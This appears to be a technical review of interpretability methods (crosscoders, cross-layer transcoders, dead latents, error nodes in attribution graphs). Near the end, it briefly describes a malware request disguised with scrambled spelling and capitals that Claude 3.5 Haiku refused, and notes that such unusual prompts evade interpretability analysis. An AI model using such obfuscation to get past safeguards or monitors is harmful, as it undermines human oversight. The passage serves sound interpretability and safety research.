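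This doesn't mean that the duplicates have returned. Functional coherence measures which layers a latent reads, but a crosscoder needs fewer latents because each one can write to several layers. A latent that reads only layer 3 but reconstructs a feature at all eight layers replaces eight SAE latents, and its functional coherence is 1. Every latent in a weakly causal crosscoder also has a functional coherence of 1, because it reads only one layer by design. Reading one layer is enough if the feature stays unchanged in the residual stream. A count of latents that fire on the same inputs but peak at different layers would show whether duplicates remain, but Demou and colleagues do not report one.

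Other tests showed problems with the standard crosscoder. On six classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story, its latents scored 13 to 18 points lower than those of SAEs in three of the four models. Many of its latents also responded to surface patterns such as digits or closing brackets. In the crosscoder for Gemma-2-2B, GPT-4o mini classified 405 latents as representing a meaning and 6,624 as representing a surface pattern.

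Demou and colleagues trace the problem to two gaps in the training setup. First, the encoder and decoder weights at each layer are separate parameters, so nothing encourages a latent to represent the same thing at different layers. Second, the loss doesn't penalise a latent for relying on a single layer. Their alternative, the fmxcoder, changes both:

- **Factorised weights.** Each weight is computed from three small matrices, one for the position in the activation vector, one for the latent and one for the layer. All latents share the layer matrices, so an update to one latent's weights at one layer also affects other layers and other latents.
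- **Layer masking.** For each token, training hides each layer from the encoder with a probability of 5 percent, but the crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. A latent that relies on one layer goes silent when that layer is hidden, which raises the error.

If each of the eight layers is hidden with 5 percent probability, at least one is hidden on about a third of tokens. On Pythia-410M, functional coherence stayed near 2 with either change alone and doubled when Demou and colleagues combined them.

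| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorised only | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

*Average F1 on six classification tasks, in percent; higher is better.*

The version without masking had the best classification scores, although on Pythia-410M its latents still depended on only about two layers. The improvement in classification must therefore come mostly from sharing weights, and making latents depend on more layers lowered the score by 5 to 9 points. Reconstruction error was between a quarter and a half lower than the standard crosscoder's, and factorisation also accounts for nearly all of that reduction.

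Some evidence suggests that broader latents are also more meaningful. In a masked fmxcoder for Gemma-2-2B, the latents with the highest functional coherence responded to groups such as US states and cities or verbs of advocacy, while those with the lowest responded to digits or code punctuation. GPT-4o mini labelled 3,319 of the fmxcoder's latents as representing a meaning, about eight times as many as in the standard crosscoder. But Demou and colleagues ran this count only with both changes in place, so it doesn't show how much masking contributed. They also trained each version only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

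### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

A CLT latent reads from only one layer, so the concern is whether it writes its effect to the right place. Olah (2025) calls the general problem mechanistic unfaithfulness. A sparse replacement can produce the same output as the original component through a different mechanism, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list.

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Lange and colleagues show this in a model that they built by hand, so that its true mechanism is known. The model takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either +1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. It does this in two steps:

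1. The first MLP block has four neurons. Two of them, ReLU(a − b − 1) and ReLU(b − a − 1), detect the two ways in which a and b can differ. The other two do the same for c and d.
2. The second block has one neuron, which adds up the four results and subtracts 1. It is positive only if both pairs differ.

Each input, intermediate result and output has its own direction in the residual stream. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents per layer. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced both blocks perfectly using only eight latents, all in the first layer. Four of them each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. Transcoders trained separately on each block recovered the two-step computation.

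The second block computes the answer from the intermediate results, and without its neuron the model produces no answer. But a reader of the CLT's graph would conclude that this block plays no part in combining those results.

### Why the loss rewards the shortcut

A calculation made for this report shows that the sparsity penalty is the cause. When the answer for an input is yes, the first block writes two results and the second writes one, each assumed to have strength 1 and its own direction. A two-step dictionary can use one latent in the first layer, with a decoder of length √2, and one in the second, with a decoder of length 1. The shortcut uses a single first-layer latent that writes all three results.

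| Cost on this input | Two steps | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Number of active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Length of all decoder vectors joined into one | √2 + 1 ≈ 2.41 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| Sum of decoder lengths over layers | √2 + 1 ≈ 2.41 | √2 + 1 ≈ 2.41 |

A TopK CLT limits the number of active latents, so the shortcut frees a slot for another latent. The standard CLT penalty uses the joined length, which also favours the shortcut, and the tanh function widens the gap. Lange and colleagues propose adding up the lengths at each layer instead, as the standard crosscoder does. In this example, the two dictionaries would then have the same penalty. But if the tanh function is applied to the summed length, the shortcut has the smaller penalty again, at about 0.98 against 1.65 when the constant c is 1. Keeping the penalties equal would require applying the function to each layer separately.

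Dictionary width limits these shortcuts, because each one needs a separate latent for every input combination it recognises. If the toy model compared ten pairs instead of two, the shortcut would need 1,024 latents, one for each combination where the answer is yes, while the original method would need only 20 neurons in the first block and one in the second. Shortcuts should therefore be most common where there are few combinations or the dictionary is very wide.

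Ameisen and colleagues found a pattern that fits this, though there are other possible explanations. They changed activations in their local replacement model and in the original model, then compared the effects. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Agreement got slightly worse as the CLT got larger, even though larger CLTs reconstructed the model better.

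### Evidence from language models

If CLTs skip steps in real models, they should use more latents in early layers than per-layer transcoders do. Lange and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small. The first layer of their CLT often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, whereas otherwise matched per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers.

The pattern is weaker in a larger model. In the CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B-Base, the number of active latents peaked in the middle of the network, at 14.4 in layer 16 of 36. From layer 5 to layer 27, the number of active latents closely followed how hard each layer was to reconstruct (correlation 0.85). Some early layers received more latents than their difficulty predicted, and the last few received very few because earlier latents were already reconstructing part of their output. This looks like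 some computation moving to earlier latents rather than a collapse into the first layer.

Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B. In the CLT's graphs, latents in the first two layers supplied nearly all of the contribution to the predicted token, while in the per-layer graphs the contribution built up steadily with depth. This difference is harder to interpret because the CLT and the per-layer transcoders came from different sources. A CLT is also meant to credit a persistent feature to the layer where it first appears, so merging true duplicates would move credit to early layers too.

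One case study addresses the difference more directly. Gemma-2-2B correctly predicts "sell" after the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. In the per-layer graph, two groups of late latents produced this prediction, one promoting forms of "sell" and the other promoting present-tense verbs. The present-tense latents also fired on 11 of 20 other prompts containing lists of such verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell" in the MIT licence. In a licence the researchers made up, it shifted the predictions from present-tense verbs to participles such as "printing".

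Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the present-tense latents in the CLT. The CLT's graph connected the prediction mainly to latents in the first two layers, which suggested that the model had memorised the licence. The per-layer graph suggested that the model combined general grammar with some memorisation. The suppression experiment supports the per-layer account, because it changed the model's output as expected from the latents' apparent role, even on text that the model cannot have memorised. Lange and colleagues caution that the true mechanism is unknown and that the intermediate step might be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

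### Latents that write beyond their own layer

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined the decoders of two open CLTs, one for Gemma-2-2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. For a latent that reads at layer ℓ, they computed the share of its squared decoder length that goes to later layers:

cross-layer decoder ratio = Σ_{k>ℓ} ‖d_{ℓ→k}‖² / Σ_{k≥ℓ} ‖d_{ℓ→k}‖²

Here d_{ℓ→k} is the vector the latent writes to layer k. A ratio of 0 means the latent writes only to its own layer, like a per-layer transcoder latent. They then compared this ratio with how closely the latent's encoder matched the nearest MLP neuron at layer ℓ.

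The correlation was negative in all eight plotted layers, four per model, and ranged from −0.59 to −0.93. Latents that didn't match a neuron generally had ratios above 0.8. In late layers, a separate group of latents that did match a neuron had ratios of around 0.5.

They consider this a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, because of a result from per-layer transcoders. They compared the transcoder's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how its output responds to small changes in the input, with that of the real MLP block. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3. The latents that copy a neuron reached about 0.3 on their own, while the remaining latents reached only about 0.05. If the same holds in CLTs, the latents that write most to later layers are the ones that correspond least to what the block does.

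Shabalin and Piotrowski call their investigation preliminary, and in their limitations section they draw no conclusion about whether the CLT latents that don't match neurons are faithful. The correlation alone can't settle this question. A neuron writes only to its own layer, so a latent that copies one should write mostly there too. A feature that several layers build together wouldn't match any single neuron, even if the CLT described it perfectly. A high ratio is also easy to reach, since a latent at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B that wrote equally to its own layer and the seven after it would have a ratio of 0.875.

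### Telling a merged copy from a missing step

The evidence supports using CLTs to find which concepts matter on a prompt, but not to count the steps between them. Merging duplicate latents is an advantage, and the GPT-2 comparison suggests that it holds when the per-layer design gets the same number of parameters. The toy model shows that the same training objective can also remove a real step without losing accuracy. How often this happens in large models is unknown because nobody has a complete account of their mechanisms to compare against.

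Lange and colleagues suggest a test for individual cases. Suppose a CLT latent at layer 3 writes to layers 3 and 8, and a per-layer graph shows an intermediate concept between them. A researcher can block what layer 8 receives from layer 3 in the original model while leaving both layers otherwise intact. Most of the behaviour should survive if the two layers were building the same feature in parallel, but it should break if layer 8 was using the result of layer 3.

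## Dead latents

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) latent writes to its own layer and every later one, so a CLT latent that never fires wastes many more weights than a dead SAE latent. The published share of dead latents in transcoders and CLTs ranges from almost zero to almost 90%, and much of this variation comes from how the models were trained.

### How a latent dies and why it stays dead

The reconstruction loss updates a latent's weights only on tokens where the latent is active. On those tokens, the latent's activation is z_i = e_i · x + b_i, and the gradient of the squared reconstruction error is −2 z_i r for the decoder vector d_i and −2 (r · d_i) x for the encoder vector e_i, where r = y − ŷ. On all other tokens, both gradients are zero. A latent that is inactive on every token therefore gets no update from this loss, even if a small change would make it useful.

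Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, separate two ways for this to happen:

- **Dead by ReLU.** The pre-activation is negative on every token, so the activation rule always returns zero.
- **Dead by TopK.** The pre-activation is positive on some tokens but never among the k largest.

A JumpReLU latent dies when its pre-activation never reaches its learned threshold. Strong sparsity pressure can cause this even if every latent starts out alive. Simon and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on an image-generation model, starting with no dead latents, and about 80 percent died under the strongest penalty. In the *CLT-Forge* training curves for a GPT-2 CLT, the number of dead latents also grows as the sparsity penalty ramps up.

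### The auxiliary loss, step by step

The usual remedy is to give dead latents a separate task that produces a gradient. In the TopK CLTs of Zhuo and colleagues, it works like this:

1. List the latents that have not fired in the last 250 training steps.
2. On each token, run a TopK selection among these latents only, pooled over all layers, and keep the 360 with the highest scores. A latent's score is the positive part of its pre-activation times the length of all its decoder vectors joined together.
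3. Decode the selected latents with their ordinary decoder vectors, which gives a vector ê_ℓ for each layer.
4. Compute the error that the live latents left at each layer, e_ℓ = y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ.
5. Add Σ_ℓ ‖e_ℓ − ê_ℓ‖², multiplied by 1/32, to the training loss.

A dead latent that points towards something the live latents miss now gets a gradient in that direction. It may then grow strong enough to be picked in the ordinary selection.

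This helps latents that are dead because of TopK. A latent that is dead because of ReLU scores zero on every token, so step 2 will seldom pick it. Simon and colleagues describe the same limit in SAEs, where the auxiliary loss sends no gradient to latents with negative pre-activations.

JumpReLU recipes use a different term. *CLT-Forge* gives it as

λ₁ Σ_ℓ Σ_i max(0, θ − a_{ℓ,i}) ‖d_{ℓ,i}‖

where θ is the threshold and d_{ℓ,i} is all of the latent's decoder vectors joined end to end. The term raises the pre-activation of every latent below the threshold, so it does reach latents that are dead by ReLU. However, it pushes them to fire more in general, not to reconstruct what is missing. The push is also proportional to the decoder's length, and training can reduce the term by shortening the decoder instead. A latent whose decoder has shrunk to almost nothing therefore gets almost no help. In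 the widest JumpReLU transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained, with about a million latents, 66 percent of the latents that didn't copy a neuron had decoders shorter than 0.1. They blame small starting weights and the sparsity penalty, but the auxiliary term may have contributed.

### Inputs with a large constant part

Simon and colleagues found that many SAE latents are dead before training starts. They trained TopK SAEs with the same design and settings on models of language, images, proteins and DNA. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72 percent were on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

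The cause was the average activation. In the layers with many dead latents, a few dimensions had large values that hardly changed from token to token. Let μ be the average activation vector and σ the vector of each dimension's standard deviation. If the biases start at zero, a latent's pre-activation splits into a constant shift and a signal that varies with the token:

e_i · x = e_i · μ + e_i · (x − μ)

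If the shift is negative enough, no token can bring the pre-activation above zero. The severity of the problem depends on one ratio:

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

The death rate at the start follows in three steps. First, encoder vectors start as random directions, so across latents the shift is roughly normally distributed with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. Second, the signal of a typical latent has standard deviation ‖σ‖/√n across tokens, and the largest signal among N tokens is about C standard deviations. Here C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 tokens, C is about 4.26. Third, a latent is dead if its shift is more negative than the largest signal can offset. The factor √n cancels, which leaves

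P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

This gives about one latent in 100,000 at γ = 1 and Φ(−0.28), or about 39 percent, at γ = 15. The fraction can't exceed 50 percent, because half of all random directions have a positive shift.

A TopK latent must also outrank the latents with the largest positive shifts, so it needs a higher activation to fire. The formula becomes Φ(t − C/γ), where t is 2.42 for an SAE with 8,192 latents and k = 64. At γ = 15, it predicts that 98 percent of latents are dead. AlphaFold3 and one layer of the protein model ESM3 both had a γ of about 15, and about 98 percent of the latents in their SAEs were dead at the start.

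Simon and colleagues then measured γ and the starting death rate for 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation between the two was 0.82 for latents dead by ReLU and 0.89 for those dead by TopK. The formula somewhat overestimates deaths by ReLU where a few tokens produce unusually strong signals, because those tokens can activate latents it predicts to be dead.

Latents dead by TopK recover much faster during training than latents dead by ReLU. In synthetic data with γ = 20, latents dead by TopK came back within about 200,000 steps, as the live latents' activations shrank. Latents dead by ReLU came back only as the SAE's bias, a vector subtracted from every input, slowly learned the average activation. With the bias frozen, they never recovered. At a γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90 percent of all latents were still dead after two million steps. The auxiliary loss helped at moderate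 γ because it stopped some latents from becoming dead by ReLU during training, but it didn't speed up the learning of the bias.

Mean-centring sets the bias to the centre of the activations before training, so training doesn't have to move it there. On a middle layer of ESM3, about 75 percent of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training and about 25 percent with the auxiliary loss. With centring, the share stayed near zero. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents also captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred SAE four times as wide.

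Centring has two limits:

- **The choice of centre matters.** A few tokens with enormous activations can distort the arithmetic mean. At one layer of the language model ModernBERT, 55 percent of latents were dead at the start without centring and 89 percent after centring on the mean. Centring on the geometric median, which outliers barely affect, left none dead.
- **Some death has another cause.** In the DNA model Evo1, four of 4,096 directions held 99 percent of the variance, so latents aligned with those directions won nearly every TopK selection. After centring, 73 percent of latents were still dead at the start. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction removed this problem.

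### Whether this carries over to transcoders

The formula depends only on the encoder and its input, not the target, so a transcoder that reads an MLP input should start with the same death rate as an SAE that reads the same activations and has the same starting weights.

Dead latents could be harder to revive in a transcoder. In the SAEs above, all latents share one bias vector, so gradients from live latents move it and can revive dead ones. A transcoder's input and output are different activations, and its output bias does not affect whether latents fire. Paulo and colleagues set the output bias to the average MLP output before training, which centres the target but not the input. Their transcoders also have an encoder bias, but it is a separate number for each latent, so a dead latent's bias gets no gradient either. CLTs built to Anthropic's recipe have no biases. In such designs, a latent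 that is dead because ReLU zeroes it seems unable to recover unless an additional training term gives it a gradient.

This is an inference from SAE results. Simon and colleagues did not train any transcoders and say only that centring "may help" them. They also managed to train SAEs without dead latents on every language model in their main comparison, so dead latents may be a small problem in the models researchers usually train transcoders on.

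The TopK CLTs of Zhuo and colleagues provide an indirect check. They have no biases, their auxiliary loss rarely reaches latents that are dead by ReLU, and the paper describes rescaling the activations but not centring them. Only about 3 percent of their latents were dead at the end of training. Even if all of these had been dead by ReLU from the start, the formula would give a γ of a little under 3. Either the constant part of the MLP inputs was modest in that model, or something else revived the latents.

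A direct test would take little compute, because a researcher can count the latents that are dead at the start without training a transcoder. They could measure γ on the MLP inputs of each layer, compare the predicted number of dead latents with the actual count, and train centred and uncentred transcoders only where γ is high. In a design with encoder biases, such as *CLT-Forge*, setting each b_i to −e_i · μ centres the input at the start of training.

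### How many tokens it takes to call a latent dead

Death rates from different papers are hard to compare because researchers check different numbers of tokens. Suppose a latent fires on average once per million tokens, at random. Its chance of looking dead depends heavily on the sample:

| Tokens checked | Where researchers used this number | Chance of looking dead |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Simon and colleagues, final evaluation | 90% |
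| About 200,000 | Shabalin and Piotrowski, comparison of widths | 82% |
| 2 million | Shabalin and Piotrowski, test of starting weights | 14% |
| About 8.2 million | Zhuo and colleagues | 0.03% |

*The last column is a calculation made for this report.*

Real latents often fire in bursts, which makes a short sample even more likely to miss them. Simon and colleagues found that their estimates levelled off by about 100,000 examples. But their SAEs had only 8,192 latents with 64 active at a time, so the average latent fired once in 128 tokens. In a transcoder with a million latents and the same number active, the average latent fires about once in 16,000 tokens, and many fire far less often.

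### Death rates in cross-layer transcoders

Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base with about 1.18 million latents each. In the JumpReLU version, 41.2 percent of the latents (about 486,000) were dead despite the auxiliary term. In the version that selects the top latents across all layers, 3.2 percent (about 38,000) were dead.

On average, a dead latent wastes more weights in a cross-layer transcoder than in a per-layer one. A latent at the first layer has one encoder vector and 36 decoder vectors, while one at the last layer has one of each. The average is 19.5 vectors, compared with two in a per-layer transcoder. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, so if the dead latents are spread evenly over the layers, about 39 billion of the JumpReLU version's 94 billion weights do nothing. For the TopK version, the figure is about 3 billion.

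Selecting across layers made almost no difference to the share of dead latents, even though a latent then has to outrank those at every other layer. The version that selects separately within each layer had 3.0 percent dead. Even at the last layer, where only 0.9 latents are active per token, the average latent would fire about 225 times in the 8.2 million tokens that Zhuo and colleagues checked. In a sample of 200,000 tokens, it would fire only five or six times, and many of the rarer latents would look dead.

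The JumpReLU result is weaker evidence against JumpReLU than the gap suggests. The JumpReLU version was the baseline for a new method and missed its sparsity target. Zhuo and colleagues found that many latents die if sparsity increases too fast, so the penalty strength needs tuning over repeated runs. They also set the auxiliary term's coefficient to 3 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the value Shabalin and Piotrowski used in their JumpReLU transcoders. The TopK versions had an easier start, with 3,600 active latents per token, falling to 360 over the first quarter of training.

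Open dictionaries show that JumpReLU CLTs can have almost no dead latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted the latents that fired at least once on web text, at a layer two-thirds of the way through each model:

| Dictionaries | Activation rule | Latents per layer | Latents that never fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, Gemma 3 1B to 27B | JumpReLU | 262,000 | 19–37% |
| Transcoders for Qwen 3 1.7B to 14B | JumpReLU | 164,000 | 1–15% |
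| Transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B | TopK | 32,000 and 131,000 | 1% and 3% |
| Skip transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B | TopK | 131,000 | 4.5% |
| CLT for Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | 16,000 | about 0% |
| CLT for Llama 3.2 1B | JumpReLU | 32,000 | 1% |

In the CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, 1 percent of latents never fired, compared with 41 percent in the JumpReLU CLT of Zhuo and colleagues, which has the same activation rule and about the same width per layer. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two CLTs differ in model size and training, and the 1 percent comes from a single layer. It does show that a JumpReLU CLT need not have a high death rate. The skip transcoder had 4.5 percent dead latents, slightly more than the 3 percent in the ordinary TopK transcoder of the same width, but the two were trained on different language models, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of the linear path.

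### Starting weights

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with two separate sets of training code. These are the shares of latents that didn't fire on about 200,000 tokens:

| Training code and activation rule | 262,000 latents | 524,000 latents | 1 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main code, TopK with k = 64 | 1% | not trained | 15% |
| Second code, JumpReLU with L0 of about 30 | 23% | 50% | 75% |
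| Second code, TopK with k = 64 | 68% | 81% | 89% |

The activation rule alone does not determine the death rate, since at 262,000 latents TopK had by far the lowest rate in one set of code and the highest in the other. With the second code, the JumpReLU dictionary gained about 61,000 live latents when its width doubled from 262,000 and none when it doubled again, so almost all the added weights were unused. Some of the increase in death rate with width, including the rise from 1 to 15 percent in the main code, may come from the short sample, which misses latents that rarely fire.

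Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that the size of the starting weights explains the dead latents. In the main code, every encoder vector starts with a length of about 0.58, whatever the dictionary's width. In the second set of code, the starting length shrinks as the dictionary widens, and a latent with a small encoder vector produces small activations that a sparsity penalty can easily push to zero. But the two sets of code also differ in other ways, including the optimiser and learning rate. One JumpReLU run with the larger starting weights still had dead latents, so the size of the weights is probably not the whole explanation.

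The direction of the starting weights also affects how many latents die. In neuron initialisation, the encoders start at neuron directions, with 10 percent random noise, and the decoders start at zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, with three random seeds per setting, and counted dead latents on 2 million tokens. Neuron initialisation significantly reduced dead latents in transcoders with fewer than 64 active latents. This is probably because the model's neurons already respond to real text, so latents that start in their directions are active on some tokens from the beginning.

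A transcoder with fewer dead latents doesn't necessarily represent more concepts, though. The layer has only 20,480 neuron directions, so a transcoder with 262,000 latents starts with about 13 noisy copies of each. Some of the latents that the method keeps alive may therefore be near-duplicates.

### Transcoders and SAEs trained the same way

Paulo and colleagues compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders trained the same way, without an auxiliary loss. They plotted latent density, the share of tokens on which each latent fires, for one layer each of Pythia-160M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma-2-2B. They saw no significant differences, though transcoders and skip transcoders had fewer latents that fire very often and more that fire rarely. They don't consider the rarely firing latents a problem because methods such as the auxiliary loss can deal with them, but they say no such method exists for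 latents that fire too often.

The plots suggest that changing the target from the activation itself to the MLP output has little effect on how many latents die. But their density axis is logarithmic, so they can't show latents that never fired, and the paper gives no counts. If transcoders have somewhat more rarely active latents than SAEs, they could also appear to have more dead latents on a short sample, even if equally many are truly dead.

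### Crosscoders

There appears to be no matched comparison of death rates in crosscoders and SAEs. The following prediction was calculated for this report using the formula from Simon and colleagues. A crosscoder's encoder sums contributions from all its layers, so the relevant γ is that of all the layers' activations joined into one vector. Suppose a crosscoder covers eight layers whose activations vary by the same amount, and γ is 1 at seven of them and 15 at the eighth. The joint γ is about 5.4, so 21 percent of the latents would be dead by ReLU at the start. Eight separate SAEs would average 5 percent, with 39 percent dead at the eighth layer and almost none elsewhere. One layer with a large constant part could therefore kill latents needed for the other seven.

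The prediction changes if researchers first rescale every layer to the same average squared length. The joint γ falls to about 1.1, and almost no latents would start dead by ReLU. But most of the eighth layer's length is constant, so rescaling shrinks its varying signal along with its shift, and the crosscoder would respond almost entirely to the other seven layers. Centring each layer before rescaling avoids both the dead latents and the lost signal. Centring is also simpler in a crosscoder than in a transcoder, because a crosscoder reconstructs its own inputs and can add the subtracted means back at the output.

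## The part of the computation left unexplained

Even a dictionary with almost no dead latents can leave part of the model unexplained. Only about 3 percent of the latents in the TopK cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) of Zhuo and colleagues were dead, yet these CLTs left more than a quarter of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. This unexplained variance should shrink as dictionaries grow if it consists of rare concepts, but not if it consists of something that a few active latents can't express.

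### What SAE errors contain

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines this for SAEs, starting from earlier scaling results. As SAEs get wider, their error falls along a power law, but the best fit includes a constant that doesn't shrink, which suggests that some error would remain at any width.

They took open SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and computed the error vector x − x̂ for about 247,000 tokens. They then looked for the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation itself:

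x − x̂ ≈ B x

On held-out tokens, B explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and about half in the main result.

A matrix could do this if, for example, a direction q is present on nearly every token, at varying strength. A latent for q would take up one of the few active slots on each of those tokens, so the SAE may leave q out. The error then contains (q · x) q, a linear function of x. But if the SAE activates the wrong latent on some tokens, the error depends on thresholds and on competition between latents, and no fixed matrix can reproduce it.

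Engels and colleagues measured what remains after adding the linear prediction to the SAE's output:

FVU_nonlinear = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + B x)

Here R² is the share of variance in the first quantity that the second explains. If an SAE leaves 20 percent of the variance unexplained and B predicts half of that, the nonlinear FVU is 10 percent. In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew wider by several orders of magnitude. Only the linearly predictable part of the error shrank, which suggests that it contains most of the concepts the SAEs had not yet learned.

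Other tests support the distinction between linear and nonlinear error. SAEs trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed their target worse than SAEs trained on the linear error, and their latents were less interpretable. Both kinds of error worsened the model's predictions in proportion to their size. Larger SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did.

Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the nonlinear error. Searching for better latent activations on each token, instead of relying on the encoder, barely helped. Predicting the error from the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers helped more. This is encouraging for CLTs, which also use latents from earlier layers. No one appears to have split the error of a transcoder or crosscoder into linear and nonlinear parts. For a transcoder, this would mean predicting y − ŷ from the MLP input x.

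### Error nodes and the two graph scores

An attribution graph has one error node for every layer and token position, so a 20-token prompt in a 36-layer model has 720 of them. Adding the errors back makes the local replacement model match the original exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which builds such graphs from transcoders, notes that this match holds only for the prompt used to build the graph. Each error node is a stored vector, so it doesn't show what the block would do on another prompt.

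Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. Both scores use the same edge weights as the path-length measure, rescaled so that the weights of the edges into each node sum to one.

- The **replacement score** is the share of influence on the output that travels from the prompt's tokens through latents alone. Any path that begins at an error node counts against it.
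- The **completeness score** is the average share of a node's direct input that comes from tokens or latents instead of error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.

Consider a graph with one token, two latents and an output:

| Receiving node | From the token | From latent A | From latent B | From error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.80 | none | none | 0.20 |
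| Latent B | none | 0.75 | none | 0.25 |
| Output | none | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Two paths lead from the token to the output. The path through A alone has strength 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24, and the path through A and then B has strength 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.36. The replacement score is their sum, 0.60.

For completeness, the weights are each node's total influence on the output. These are 0.60 for B, 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.75 for A, and 1 for the output itself. The score is

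(0.75 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.90) / (0.75 + 0.60 + 1) ≈ 0.83

The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If every node receives a share f of its input from tokens and latents, only fⁿ of the influence along an n-step path is free of error.

### How much the first large CLTs explained

Ameisen and colleagues reported the reconstruction error of their two largest CLTs, as a normalised average over layers:

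| Model | Latents in the CLT | L0 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

The CLT for Haiku had three times as many latents as the other CLT, and more than twice as many were active on each token, but it left nearly twice as large a share of the MLP outputs unexplained. Two models are too few to establish a trend, although error fell in both as the CLTs grew. Even an error of 11.5 percent matters a good deal in practice, since the replacement model built from that CLT matched the original model's top prediction on only about half of the test prompts. Errors compound across layers because later latents read activations that earlier errors have changed.

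They also compared a CLT with per-layer transcoders of the same total size, 10 million latents. On one example prompt, the scores were:

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so both dictionaries accounted for about four-fifths of a typical node's input. The gap in replacement scores could come almost entirely from path length. The formula fⁿ gives 0.61 for 0.80 to the power 2.2, and 0.37 for 0.78 to the power 4.0. On a different prompt, the measured average path lengths were 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for the per-layer transcoders, close to these exponents.

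This calculation is approximate, but it suggests that the replacement score shares a weakness with path length, because it can also improve when a CLT skips a step that the model takes.

Ameisen and colleagues found that, across many prompts, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change they made. Adding latents also helped a lot, but with diminishing returns.

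Readers usually see a pruned graph, which explains less of the computation than the full one. For a prompt about an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, counting the pruned nodes as errors. The default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a stricter one left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

### A prompt made almost entirely of error nodes

Averages hide prompts on which the method fails completely. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. In the attribution graph, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Latents related to refusal appeared at the start of the model's answer, but the researchers couldn't trace what had activated them.

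They think the cause is how much the prompt differs from ordinary text, and so from the CLT's training data. This is a serious limitation for safety work, because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts on purpose. The average FVU on ordinary text is a poor guide to the FVU on such prompts.

Some unexplained computation never shows up as error nodes at all, so a graph could score 1.0 on both measures and still miss the main step. Ameisen and colleagues give examples of three kinds:

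- **Attention.** The graphs take attention patterns as given. Asked to choose the year in which the Second World War ended, Haiku answered "B". The graph traced this to a latent that fires on tokens after the correct option's letter, but not to how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The researchers found three other latents that fire on correct answers, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role.
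- **Latents that stay silent.** The graphs show only active latents. Haiku has latents for "can't answer" that other latents suppress when it recognises a name. To explain a made-up answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" latents were silent, but they aren't in the graph.
- **Imprecise labels.** A person's label for a latent is typically much coarser than the pattern of inputs that activates it. The scores count the latent's influence as explained either way.

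### Error by layer in Qwen3-8B

The cross-layer transcoders that Zhuo and colleagues trained for the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base had the most error in the middle layers. In one version, with exactly ten latents active at each layer, the fraction of variance unexplained averaged 27.64 percent but varied widely by layer. It was about 5 to 12 percent in the first few layers, rose above 40 percent in layers 15 to 19, and fell below 4 percent in the last layer. Ameisen and colleagues found that latents in the middle layers are also often more abstract and harder to label.

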